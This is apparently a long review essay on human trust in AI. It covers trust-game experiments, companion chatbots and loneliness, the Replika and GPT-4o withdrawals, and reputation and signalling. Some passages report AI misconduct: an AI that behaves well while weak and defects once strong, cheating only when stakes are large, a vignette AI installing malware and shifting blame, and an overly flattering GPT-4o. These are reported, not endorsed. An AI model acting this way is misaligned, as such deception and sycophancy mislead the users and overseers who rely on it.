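One explanation is that the experiments measure different things: whether people expect good treatment from a machine, and whether they feel obliged to treat it well. The pooled gap was small for expecting good treatment and large for feeling obliged to give it. The receivers who returned less money to someone represented by ChatGPT, for example, were not judging its reliability. This distinction fits the results better than the idea that people trust a machine's competence but doubt its care. Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap in perceived competence than in likeability, and the AI label lowered the perceived reliability of medical advice as much as its perceived empathy.

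Results also depend on who is in the sample. Suppose that AI support scores 0.72 points above human support among people who would choose it, as in Shi and colleagues' data, and no better among everyone else. If 70 per cent of the participants would choose an AI, the average advantage is 0.50 points. If 30 per cent would, it is 0.22. Two teams using the same chatbot could therefore report different results because they recruited different people. When people can choose whether to use an AI system, its users will mostly be those already willing to trust it, so experiments with assigned partners probably understate how well it does with its users and overstate how well it would do with everyone else.

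It is less clear how much it matters whose money is at stake. Dvorak and colleagues found that people did not treat an AI normally even when it acted for a human, which suggests that they don't give less to machines simply because machines have no use for money. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they acted for a human. The AI label cost £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. The difference was negligible, although the data narrowly failed to rule out a small one. They also cite bargaining studies in which people treated an AI more favourably once they understood that a human would benefit. The evidence mostly suggests that a person who sends an AI to negotiate will bear some of the cost of the label.

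The age of the AI models tested explains less than one might expect. Better models could close the competence gap that Zhou and colleagues found with older machines, and the AI in Shi and colleagues' experiments got similar results with models from 2024 and 2026. But the effect of a label depends on what people think AI is like, since the content is the same whichever label it carries. The 2026 bargaining experiment used no AI, so a better model could not have raised the players' earnings. A change in people's idea of AI could change the result, but ten rounds with the same partners were not enough to change that idea in the experiment.

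## Can an AI that is open about what it is earn trust over time?

People are often wary at first of an AI that says it is one, but in one experiment they came to prefer it to humans within ten rounds of a game played for money. The AI systems in that game treated people much better than the humans did, and everyone could see it. Longer trials, in which people talked to a chatbot regularly for two to four weeks, mostly measured how much people enjoyed it, whether they would miss it and how lonely they felt.

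### Choosing between humans and bots

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed the trust game so that AI systems competed with humans for other people's money. In each round, a selector had 10 points and could either keep them or give them all to one of two candidates. A chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return.

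Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates the same question, and she often asked how much they would return. At the end of the round she saw how much each had decided to return, including the candidate she had not chosen.

Each group had five selectors, five human candidates and five bots that ran on GPT-4o. The researchers gave each bot a name and a character and explained the rules, but suggested no strategy. Players were anonymous and met new combinations of partners each round, so a selector could learn how bots in general behaved but could not get to know any particular bot. The three studies had 975 human participants.

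In the first study, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates. Choosing a bot therefore nearly doubled a selector's money on average, while choosing a human earned her about one extra point. The bots' returns also varied less (a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 6.5) and matched their promises more closely.

Selectors in the first study did not know that some candidates were bots, and they chose bots and humans about equally often. They could have told the two apart, since the bots' messages were about two and a half times as long, and always picking the longer reply would have found a bot 95 per cent of the time when one was available. But selectors expected nearly the same return from both, because they credited humans with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the humans' greed. An undisclosed AI may therefore gain little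 from behaving very well.

In the second study, some selectors saw an icon that showed whether each candidate was a human or a bot. The table shows how often selectors chose each kind. In the remaining rounds, the selectors kept their points.

| Condition | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, identity hidden | All 9 | 41% | 45% |
| Study 2, identity shown | First 2 | 36% | 53% |
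| Study 2, identity shown | Last 5 of 10 | 54% | 39% |
| Study 3, identity hidden | Last 9 of 18 | 50% | 41% |

In the first two rounds, selectors who saw the icons chose humans more often than bots, even though they expected slightly more from bots (13.7 points against 12.1, a difference that could be chance). Low expectations therefore don't explain their early reluctance to choose bots. They seem to have preferred dealing with a human, even if it meant getting fewer points.

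The preference then reversed. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two studies, reports that by the last round selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. The difference in how often they chose each kind was only just significant both early (p = 0.038) and late (p = 0.045), since that condition had 15 groups. But the same reversal appeared in the third study, where new groups played 18 rounds.

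Selectors probably remained somewhat reluctant to choose bots. If the game paired candidates at random, seven out of nine pairs contained at least one bot, so a selector who always invested and took a bot whenever she could would have chosen one in 78 per cent of rounds. Selectors actually chose bots in 54 per cent of rounds.

In the third study, bots also overtook humans when their identity was hidden, so people can learn without labels if they have enough time. However, many of these selectors stopped investing altogether, and those with less accurate expectations were more likely to stop. Disclosure made people less likely to choose the bots at first, but it let the bots get credit for what they did.

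### When good conduct makes no difference

The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues had the opposite result. Ten rounds did not noticeably reduce the disadvantage of being labeled an AI. The players labeled as AI were actually humans with nothing better to offer than anyone else, and their opponents lost nothing by being wary, because a player who offers an AI less may keep more. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a selector who turned down a bot for a human lost about 8 points on average. The two results are consistent if people get over their wariness when it costs them money and keep it when it doesn't.

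Jiang and colleagues' bots returned 68 per cent more than the humans did. An AI adviser is unlikely to beat a good human adviser by that much, and we don't know whether a 10 per cent advantage would be enough to earn trust.

An older experiment, in which players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them, also failed to overcome distrust. A program posing as a human was better than real humans at getting people to cooperate, and the researchers hoped that people who knew it was a program would come to cooperate with it too. "Sadly, we failed at this goal," the computer scientist Talal Rahwan told Scientific American.

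One possible reason is that players in such a game have to take a risk to learn anything. Someone who betrays the program from the start may never find out that it would have cooperated. Jiang and colleagues' selectors learned what the bots would have returned even when they had chosen a human. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get this information without taking a risk. A client who refuses to use an AI adviser doesn't learn how its advice would have turned out, unless friends who use it tell her.

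Labelling an AI can also have no effect because nobody can tell who did what. In the group game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players saw only the group's combined contributions. Labelling one member as AI changed what people contributed by less than 5 per cent of what they had to spend, if at all. The researchers suggest this was because players could not trace any contribution to the AI. An AI in that position avoids people's wariness, but it can't build a good reputation either.

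### After a mistake

Good experience with an AI might count for little if a single error could undo it. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had watched the model perform were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

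In Jiang and colleagues' game, by contrast, watching the machines made people more willing to choose them. The difference may be that forecasts are nearly always slightly wrong, so anyone who watches a forecaster sees errors, while the bots hardly ever did anything that looked like an error. The selector lost points only if a bot returned fewer than 10, which was more than two and a half standard deviations below the bots' average return.

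Losing confidence in machines faster can even be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks that a program is probably sound and wrong 1 per cent of the time, but that there is a 5 per cent chance that it is faulty and wrong half the time. She expects it to be wrong 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 3.5 per cent of the time. After one error, the probability that it is faulty rises to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

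and the error rate she expects rises to about 37 per cent. If she knows that a human colleague makes careless slips 3.5 per cent of the time, one more slip tells her nothing new. Five correct answers in a row would bring the program's expected error rate back down to about 5 per cent, but she will only see them if she goes on using it. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who think of machines as either working or broken would react.

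Recent papers often repeat the finding without testing it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, describe trust in AI as brittle and known to collapse rapidly after errors, but they take this from earlier work. In their own experiment, 102 Colombian students read 30 imaginary situations in which no one made a mistake, and moved a slider to show whether they would rather ask an AI or a human for guidance.

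The students preferred the AI for factual questions and humans for social ones. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas fitted a model that treats each choice as a gradual build-up of evidence for one side. They used reaction times to estimate whether the students initially leaned towards either side and how quickly the evidence built up. The students started close to neutral, so their preferences came from the question rather than a general bias for or against machines. However, the AI was always on the left of the screen, and the situations were imaginary, so the students' choices had no consequences.

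If people go to an AI mainly for facts, factual errors should damage their trust most, and these errors are often easy to catch. Bad personal advice is harder to recognise, so an AI companion could keep a user's confidence for longer than an AI accountant of the same quality.

### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of companion use depend heavily on what researchers count. Before a trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of those who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship.

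For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) surveyed 284 American families through an online research platform. They also cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used AI companions, including general chatbots used socially. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of how many people describe a bond.

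| Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British adults | Used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| British adults | Did so weekly | 8% |
| British adults | Did so daily | 4% |
| Americans aged 11–15 (Kim and colleagues' families) | Had ever used a companion app | 58% |
| Their parents | Had ever used a companion app | 52% |
| Americans aged 13–17 | Had ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | About 75% |
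| Americans | Had an emotionally intimate or romantic relationship with an AI | Nearly a third |
| Students in one survey | Had a romantic relationship with a chatbot | About 19% |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile with the British ones. Only a third of British adults used AI for company at all in a year, and 4 per cent did so every day, so it is surprising that nearly a third of Americans would have a close relationship with an AI. The countries may differ, but respondents may also have counted a single flirtatious conversation as a relationship. The British sample is the most reliable guide to how common regular use is among adults, and it suggests about one in twelve.

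Kim and colleagues also showed the young people two versions of a chatbot's conversation with an upset student. In one, the chatbot spoke warmly and promised to always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but said it had no feelings. Those who preferred the warm version had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other or liked both. This fits the suggestion that people who lack human company become close to machines most easily.

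### A month of conversations

Kirk and colleagues tested how people's feelings about a warm AI change over time. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open language model, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this "steering vector" in different amounts, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Participants talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics.

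On the first day, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones slightly more each day. This is some evidence that people become less reserved towards a plainly mechanical partner through ordinary use. They rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout.

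Their attachment changed differently. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month, faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues treated the sadness as a measure of wanting the AI, compared it with how much each person liked the AI, and grouped people by how the two had changed.

| | Wanted it more | Did not want it more |
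|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 per cent who wanted the AI more while liking it less show the pattern psychologists associate with dependence, but some of them had used the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the experiment's ending.

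At the end of a month of conversations, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, which would mean that roughly 28 per cent of that group did so. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the goodbyes were politeness, and that a month of conversations made people somewhat more likely to say goodbye.

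Participants were most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI and found it the most appealing, while the warmest version put people off. They clearly noticed when the AI could remember earlier conversations, but its memory had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. An AI that is open about being an AI may therefore depend less on perfect recall than one passing for a human friend.

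### Better company than nobody?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with the AI brought no detectable improvement in people's emotional health, loneliness or social lives. Other trials also found little benefit, and one found harm.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that participants ended the month slightly less lonely but saw slightly less of other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more.

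A study from CESifo, a Munich-based economics research network, included the missing comparison group. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the other half carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the others they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family.

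This is the strongest evidence so far that time with a chatbot can replace time with people. But Osmonbekov gives no effect sizes, and in a sample this large even a tiny change can be statistically significant. The researchers also told participants to talk to a chatbot, and people who choose to talk to one may benefit more.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues of 296 students in their first term at university. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence about their lives. Those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who wrote the daily sentence, although they felt better right after a conversation.

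Sam showed more empathy than the human partners, but students showed far less empathy to Sam than to each other. The researchers suspect that caring for someone helps create a bond. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also invite you to a party. At the end, a third of the students paired with a human exchanged contact details, while very few of those paired with Sam kept using it.

The comparison was slightly biased towards the humans. The student pairs had met briefly in person before they began, and a student who wanted to keep talking to a chatbot could find one anywhere, while a particular classmate was harder to replace. Still, after two weeks of messages, many strangers had started a relationship that they wanted to continue. Students seldom did so with the chatbot, even though its replies were patient and attentive.

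The trials gave people little time to form a friendship. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in all, and even the heaviest user, at almost 28 minutes a day, reached only about 13 hours. Hall estimates that a casual friendship takes 40 to 60 hours, so these experiments can't rule out that a bond with a disclosed AI forms later.

### Attachment, habit and trust

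Someone who returns to an AI every evening may be attached to it, be in the habit of using it, or trust it. Attachment means she would miss that particular AI. Habit means she opens the app because she always does at ten o'clock, and another app might do as well. Trust, in the sense of accepting risk, means she would act on its advice about her savings or tell it something that could harm her if it got out.

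Trust, emotional closeness and how human a chatbot seems appear to have partly different causes. Kadambi and colleagues independently varied the warmth and competence of chatbots that participants talked to. Raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust ratings by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while doing the same with warmth increased them by 0.6. Warmth raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no clear effect on them. Likewise, the warm version of the conversation that Kim and colleagues showed to young people raised emotional closeness by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but trust by only 0.3.

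These ratings came after a few minutes of conversation or reading, and participants risked nothing. But they are consistent with the earlier experiment, in which people sent a friendlier chatbot more messages but no more money. A company that makes its AI warmer should therefore expect to gain more affection than trust.

Trust might still encourage attachment. Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. The result was exploratory, and it could equally mean that people prone to dependence trust more readily.

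The best hint that trust itself can grow comes from how comfortable people felt sharing personal information with the AI. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores for sadness at parting or for feeling understood. Those who talked about emotional matters scored higher than those who talked about politics, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to about 9 by the fourth. This comfort may indicate trust, because confiding in someone makes a person vulnerable. But participants may have been relying on the university's promise of confidentiality, or may have thought of the AI as something like a diary, which could not betray them.

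Jiang and colleagues' selectors risked money, but on anonymous bots they met only briefly. Participants in the month-long trials got to know one AI, but had almost nothing to lose by trusting it. A trial could combine the two by having people play the trust game with the same AI at the start and end of several months of conversation, and with an unfamiliar AI for comparison. If they sent more to the familiar AI, the relationship would have earned their trust. Equal amounts would suggest that they had only become more comfortable with machines.

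## Whose track record is it when an AI can be copied, updated and withdrawn?

A track record is useful only if people will be dealing with the same party that earned it. With humans this is rarely in doubt, since a doctor has the same face, licence and memories from one year to the next. But an AI system can be renamed, run as thousands of copies, changed overnight by an update, or retired by its maker.

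### When a new name costs nothing

The threat of losing future business keeps a trader honest only if he can't come back as a stranger after cheating. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied settings where he can, such as the internet. They found that a good deal of cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations.

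The trading game from earlier, in which honest partners gain 3 each and a cheat gains 5 and leaves an honest partner with 0, shows why. Suppose established traders cheat every newcomer once and deal honestly with him after that. A cheat who takes a new name then gains an extra 2 now and loses 3 in the next exchange. If δ is the weight he puts on the next exchange, honesty is at least as good for him when 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least two thirds. If newcomers are cheated in their first two exchanges, the condition is 3δ + 3δ² ≥ 2, and a weight of about 0.46 is enough.

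Honest newcomers are distrusted because nobody can tell them from cheats who have returned under new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Van Deursen's lecture slides on *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* cover two remedies, charging for names and having people commit to one.

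A lasting identity does not have to be a legal one. Moore (2018) argues that a pseudonym will do if it stays stable within a particular setting, so an AI persona could in principle earn a record of its own. But personas are even easier to create than usernames. The Chinese dating studio ran more than 4,700 of them in two weeks. Dues that require patience also deter an AI less than a person, since an AI can make small talk under thousands of names at once.

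### Four things a record could belong to

| The record belongs to | What stays the same | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | A name, a character and a shared history | The operator drops the name |
| The copy | One person's conversations and the memory of them | The operator deletes the memory |
| The model | The trained network that produces the behaviour | The developer updates or retires it |
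| The company | A legal name, staff and property | The company closes or is sold |

The company's identity is the hardest to shed, and the law already treats the company as one party. The model is the best guide to future behaviour, but its name may cover several systems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT, then reversed the update because it had made the model too flattering. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who thought she had known GPT-4o for a year had probably dealt with several systems.

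### A million clean dealings

If the record belongs to the model, copying is a great advantage, because every copy adds to the same record. Suppose that a system fails in a proportion p of its dealings and that dealings are independent. The chance of no failures in n dealings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

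(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A million dealings without a failure therefore imply a failure rate below about 3 in a million. A system with 10,000 relationships and one dealing a day in each would complete a million in 100 days. A human who completed 20 dealings every working day for 40 years would reach 200,000, which, if none failed, would imply a failure rate below about 15 in a million.

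The record covers only failures that somebody noticed. If only one victim in ten realises that the system has cheated him, the limit rises to 30 in a million. The record also describes only dealings like those already observed, and a million of them may include very few of the kind that matters. The table shows how much we could learn about other risks from the same 100 days, assuming that 20 of the million dealings involved more than $100,000.

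| Kind of failure | Clean cases on record | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary dealing | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| In a dealing worth over $100,000 | 20 | 14% |
| In all copies on the same day | 100 days | 3% a day |

The last row matters because copies share their faults. A market crash or a newly discovered trick for manipulating the model could affect every copy at once, whereas 10,000 human advisers would react in different ways.

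The figure for large dealings assumes that the system is not choosing when to behave honestly. A system that intended to cheat only when the gain was large enough would have a perfect record until it cheated, as a human swindler would. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough not to need its makers' approval.

An update weakens the record in a different way. If a new version has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes it fail once in 1,000 dealings, that alone adds an expected 10 failures per million dealings, three times the limit that the old record had set. A faulty version would almost certainly fail during its first 10,000 dealings, which would take this system a day. So a busy system can quickly rebuild its record for everyday work, though it might take years to do so for rare and expensive decisions.

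### When one AI behaves badly

People may also judge an AI by what other AIs have done. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers got the blame for the disruption. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

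In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 participants rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows their ratings.

| Group | After normal conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

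In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, one chatbot's misconduct harmed the reputation of chatbots in general about as much as one human assistant's misconduct harmed that of human assistants, with no significant difference between the two. A double standard appeared only in the second experiment, where misconduct by an agent named Ezal counted against all AIs when Ezal was described as an AI, but not against all humans when Ezal was described as human. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as less varied than humans.

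The researchers conclude that people judged AIs more harshly, but even after the misconduct, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. Participants may have learned more from the story about the AI because they already knew how badly humans can behave. The experiments also measured moral judgements about an imaginary office, and participants never had to entrust anything to anyone.

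Other studies measure something closer to trust. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI's mistakes over welfare benefits lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistakes lowered their opinion of other humans. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes work by de Santana and colleagues, who found that people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly.

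Some AI systems generalise in the same way. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models checked a proven teammate's work 60 to 85 per cent less often. After a single failure, some models resumed checks only on the teammate responsible, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Trust returned more slowly than it had formed.

Blaming every copy for one copy's misconduct is reasonable when they run the same model. Blaming another company's model is less reasonable, but a person talking to a persona usually can't tell which model is behind it, so a well-behaved AI loses trust when others misbehave. It can also gain trust when others behave well, since the selectors in Jiang and colleagues' study came to prefer bots as a group after the bots had treated them generously.

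### Replika in 2023

About half the users of Replika, an American companion app, treat their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of turnover. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere.

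Replika companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

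De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and their share of all posts rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change very likely caused the reaction. But the forums attract the keenest users, and daily posts quadrupled, so different people may have been posting afterwards.

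To test the cause, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 51 when the imagined update made the companion cold and 8 when it changed nothing. The option of going back to the old version lowered the first average to 39 but raised the second to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

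In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their AI companion had been improved. Mourning averaged 21 when the companion only became better with language, and 40 when it could also talk with more than 8,000 other people at once and love over 600 of them. Copying gives an AI its enormous shared track record, but a user who values being special to her companion may see its relationships with others as a loss.

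The reaction to Replika was not unique. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that, in the Reddit data from this list, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the events. Unless users lost the companion altogether, an event was listed only if it provoked a documented negative reaction, so the list can't show how often people accept a change calmly.

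### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general assistant, but many people used it for company. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

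OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). This figure understates the model's appeal, because most users had no subscription and could not choose it. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it and that some cancelled their subscriptions. Small also reports that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention the model, which critics thought dangerously quick to agree with vulnerable people.

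Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Digital Matters, a small technology site, says in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that this access will end in January 2027. The campaign to save the model was still going in October 2026. QbitAI's Chinese-language article *Eight months after its withdrawal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going* (2026) describes a new proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others can run it.

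### Persona, model or company?

In both cases the companion's name and the record of past conversations survived, but people still felt they had lost someone. Replika's users missed how their companion had behaved, and getting the old behaviour back helped. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

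Lai examined 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent expressed dependence on it for work. Few people talked of moving their companion to another service. Wu found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the relationship, 31 per cent mentioned its manner or the quality of its replies, and 11 per cent mentioned personalised help or shared history.

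However, people who had happily moved their companion to a new model had little reason to post under #Keep4o. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu, who used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, counted 6,270. Reactions seem to vary more without such a campaign. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service and others mourned its loss as a death, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai summarises.

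Users can evidently trust a model while distrusting the company that runs it. People showed little sign of being attached to OpenAI. The most common theme in Wu's posts was how the company had handled the matter and whether users could trust it. One user told its chief executive that this was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". The proposal to publish the model would let people keep GPT-4o without OpenAI.

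The company that runs an AI model decides whether it will still be available next month, even if users trust it. In 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before withdrawing a model. An AI system that promises to be someone's friend for years can keep that promise only if its operator keeps the system available, so users need evidence about the operator as well.

Models are also retired quickly compared with the time it takes to form a friendship. By Wu's count, 641 days passed between GPT-4o's release and its retirement from ChatGPT, barely more than the 600 days a close friendship would take to form at 20 minutes a day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release.

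## Can an AI show that it is trustworthy when it has nothing to lose?

People often trust someone partly because he would suffer for cheating them. A dishonest plumber may lose his customers, and a friend who passes on secrets may lose the friendship. An AI system has no obvious stake of this kind. Its operator can lose money and reputation, but the system itself owns nothing and may return under a new name.

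### Signals that a cheat can't afford

People can't see honesty directly, so they go by signs such as a steady look, a familiar accent or a firm promise, which a cheat has reason to copy. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta therefore argued that anyone deciding whether to trust a stranger must judge both whether he is honest and whether his signs of honesty are genuine.

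In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such a sign deserves belief. If able people find it easier to get a degree, for example, employers can infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. In general, a signal is informative if trustworthy people gain enough from being trusted to justify the effort or expense of sending it, but untrustworthy people don't.

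Suppose that being trusted is worth 100 to anyone, and that an honest person loses 20 by sending a signal while a dishonest person loses 150. Only honest people will send it. The other rows of the table show how easily a signal can fail to separate honest people from dishonest ones.

| Situation | Honest sender's gain | Dishonest sender's gain | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal costs the honest 20 and the dishonest 150 | 80 | −50 | The honest |
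| A machine cuts both costs to 1 | 99 | 99 | Everyone |
| Costs are 20 and 150, but being trusted is worth 200 | 180 | 50 | Everyone |
| Signal costs everyone 20 | 80 | 80 | Everyone |

If half of all strangers are honest, a person who receives the signal in the first case can be sure that the sender is honest. In the other cases the chance is still one half, so she learns nothing from the signal. The third row shows that a signal can be good enough for small favours and useless for large ones. The last row matters most for AI. A system cannot prove its honesty just by spending a lot of computing power, because a dishonest system could spend the same amount.

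Most everyday talk takes no sacrifice, and people believe it anyway because liars get into trouble. *An illicit theory of costly signaling*, an online essay, points out that this deterrent fails when lies are hard to catch, when the gains from lying are very large, or when speakers don't depend on good relations with the people they deceive. An AI with 10,000 replaceable contacts fits the last case well.

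### When a machine writes the application

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to written job proposals as a signal to employers when language models made them easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers hire people for one-off tasks, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The two economists collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs and had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

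Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value such proposals, since workers who put more effort into them were more likely to finish the job. By 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, while the average time spent applying had fallen from 88 seconds to 65. Employers now gave the score far less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less effort tended to score higher.

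Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Nobody has observed such a shift in actual hiring, and the completion rate for real jobs was 99 per cent of its earlier level. Employers may also have valued proposals less because they had more to read, as applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

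In the simulation, employers lost almost nothing because the less able workers also charged less. The able workers lost the most, since they could no longer show that they were better. A trustworthy AI would be in the same position if untrustworthy ones could produce the same reassuring words.

### Paying for a long future

A signal that costs everyone the same can still show who is trustworthy if honest people gain more from being trusted. Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* models this with people who want a long relationship and people who will cheat once and leave.

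The trading game from earlier, which pays 3 for an honest deal, 5 for cheating and 1 for no deal, can illustrate this. Suppose that a cheated partner never returns. A trader who values each deal at 0.9 times the one before expects 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 from an honest relationship, while a trader who cheats and leaves gets 5. If both must first give a gift that costs 10, the honest trader still ends with 20, but the cheater ends with −5 and would do better to take the 1 for no deal. Any gift that costs between 4 and 29 would be worth giving for the honest trader but not for the cheater.

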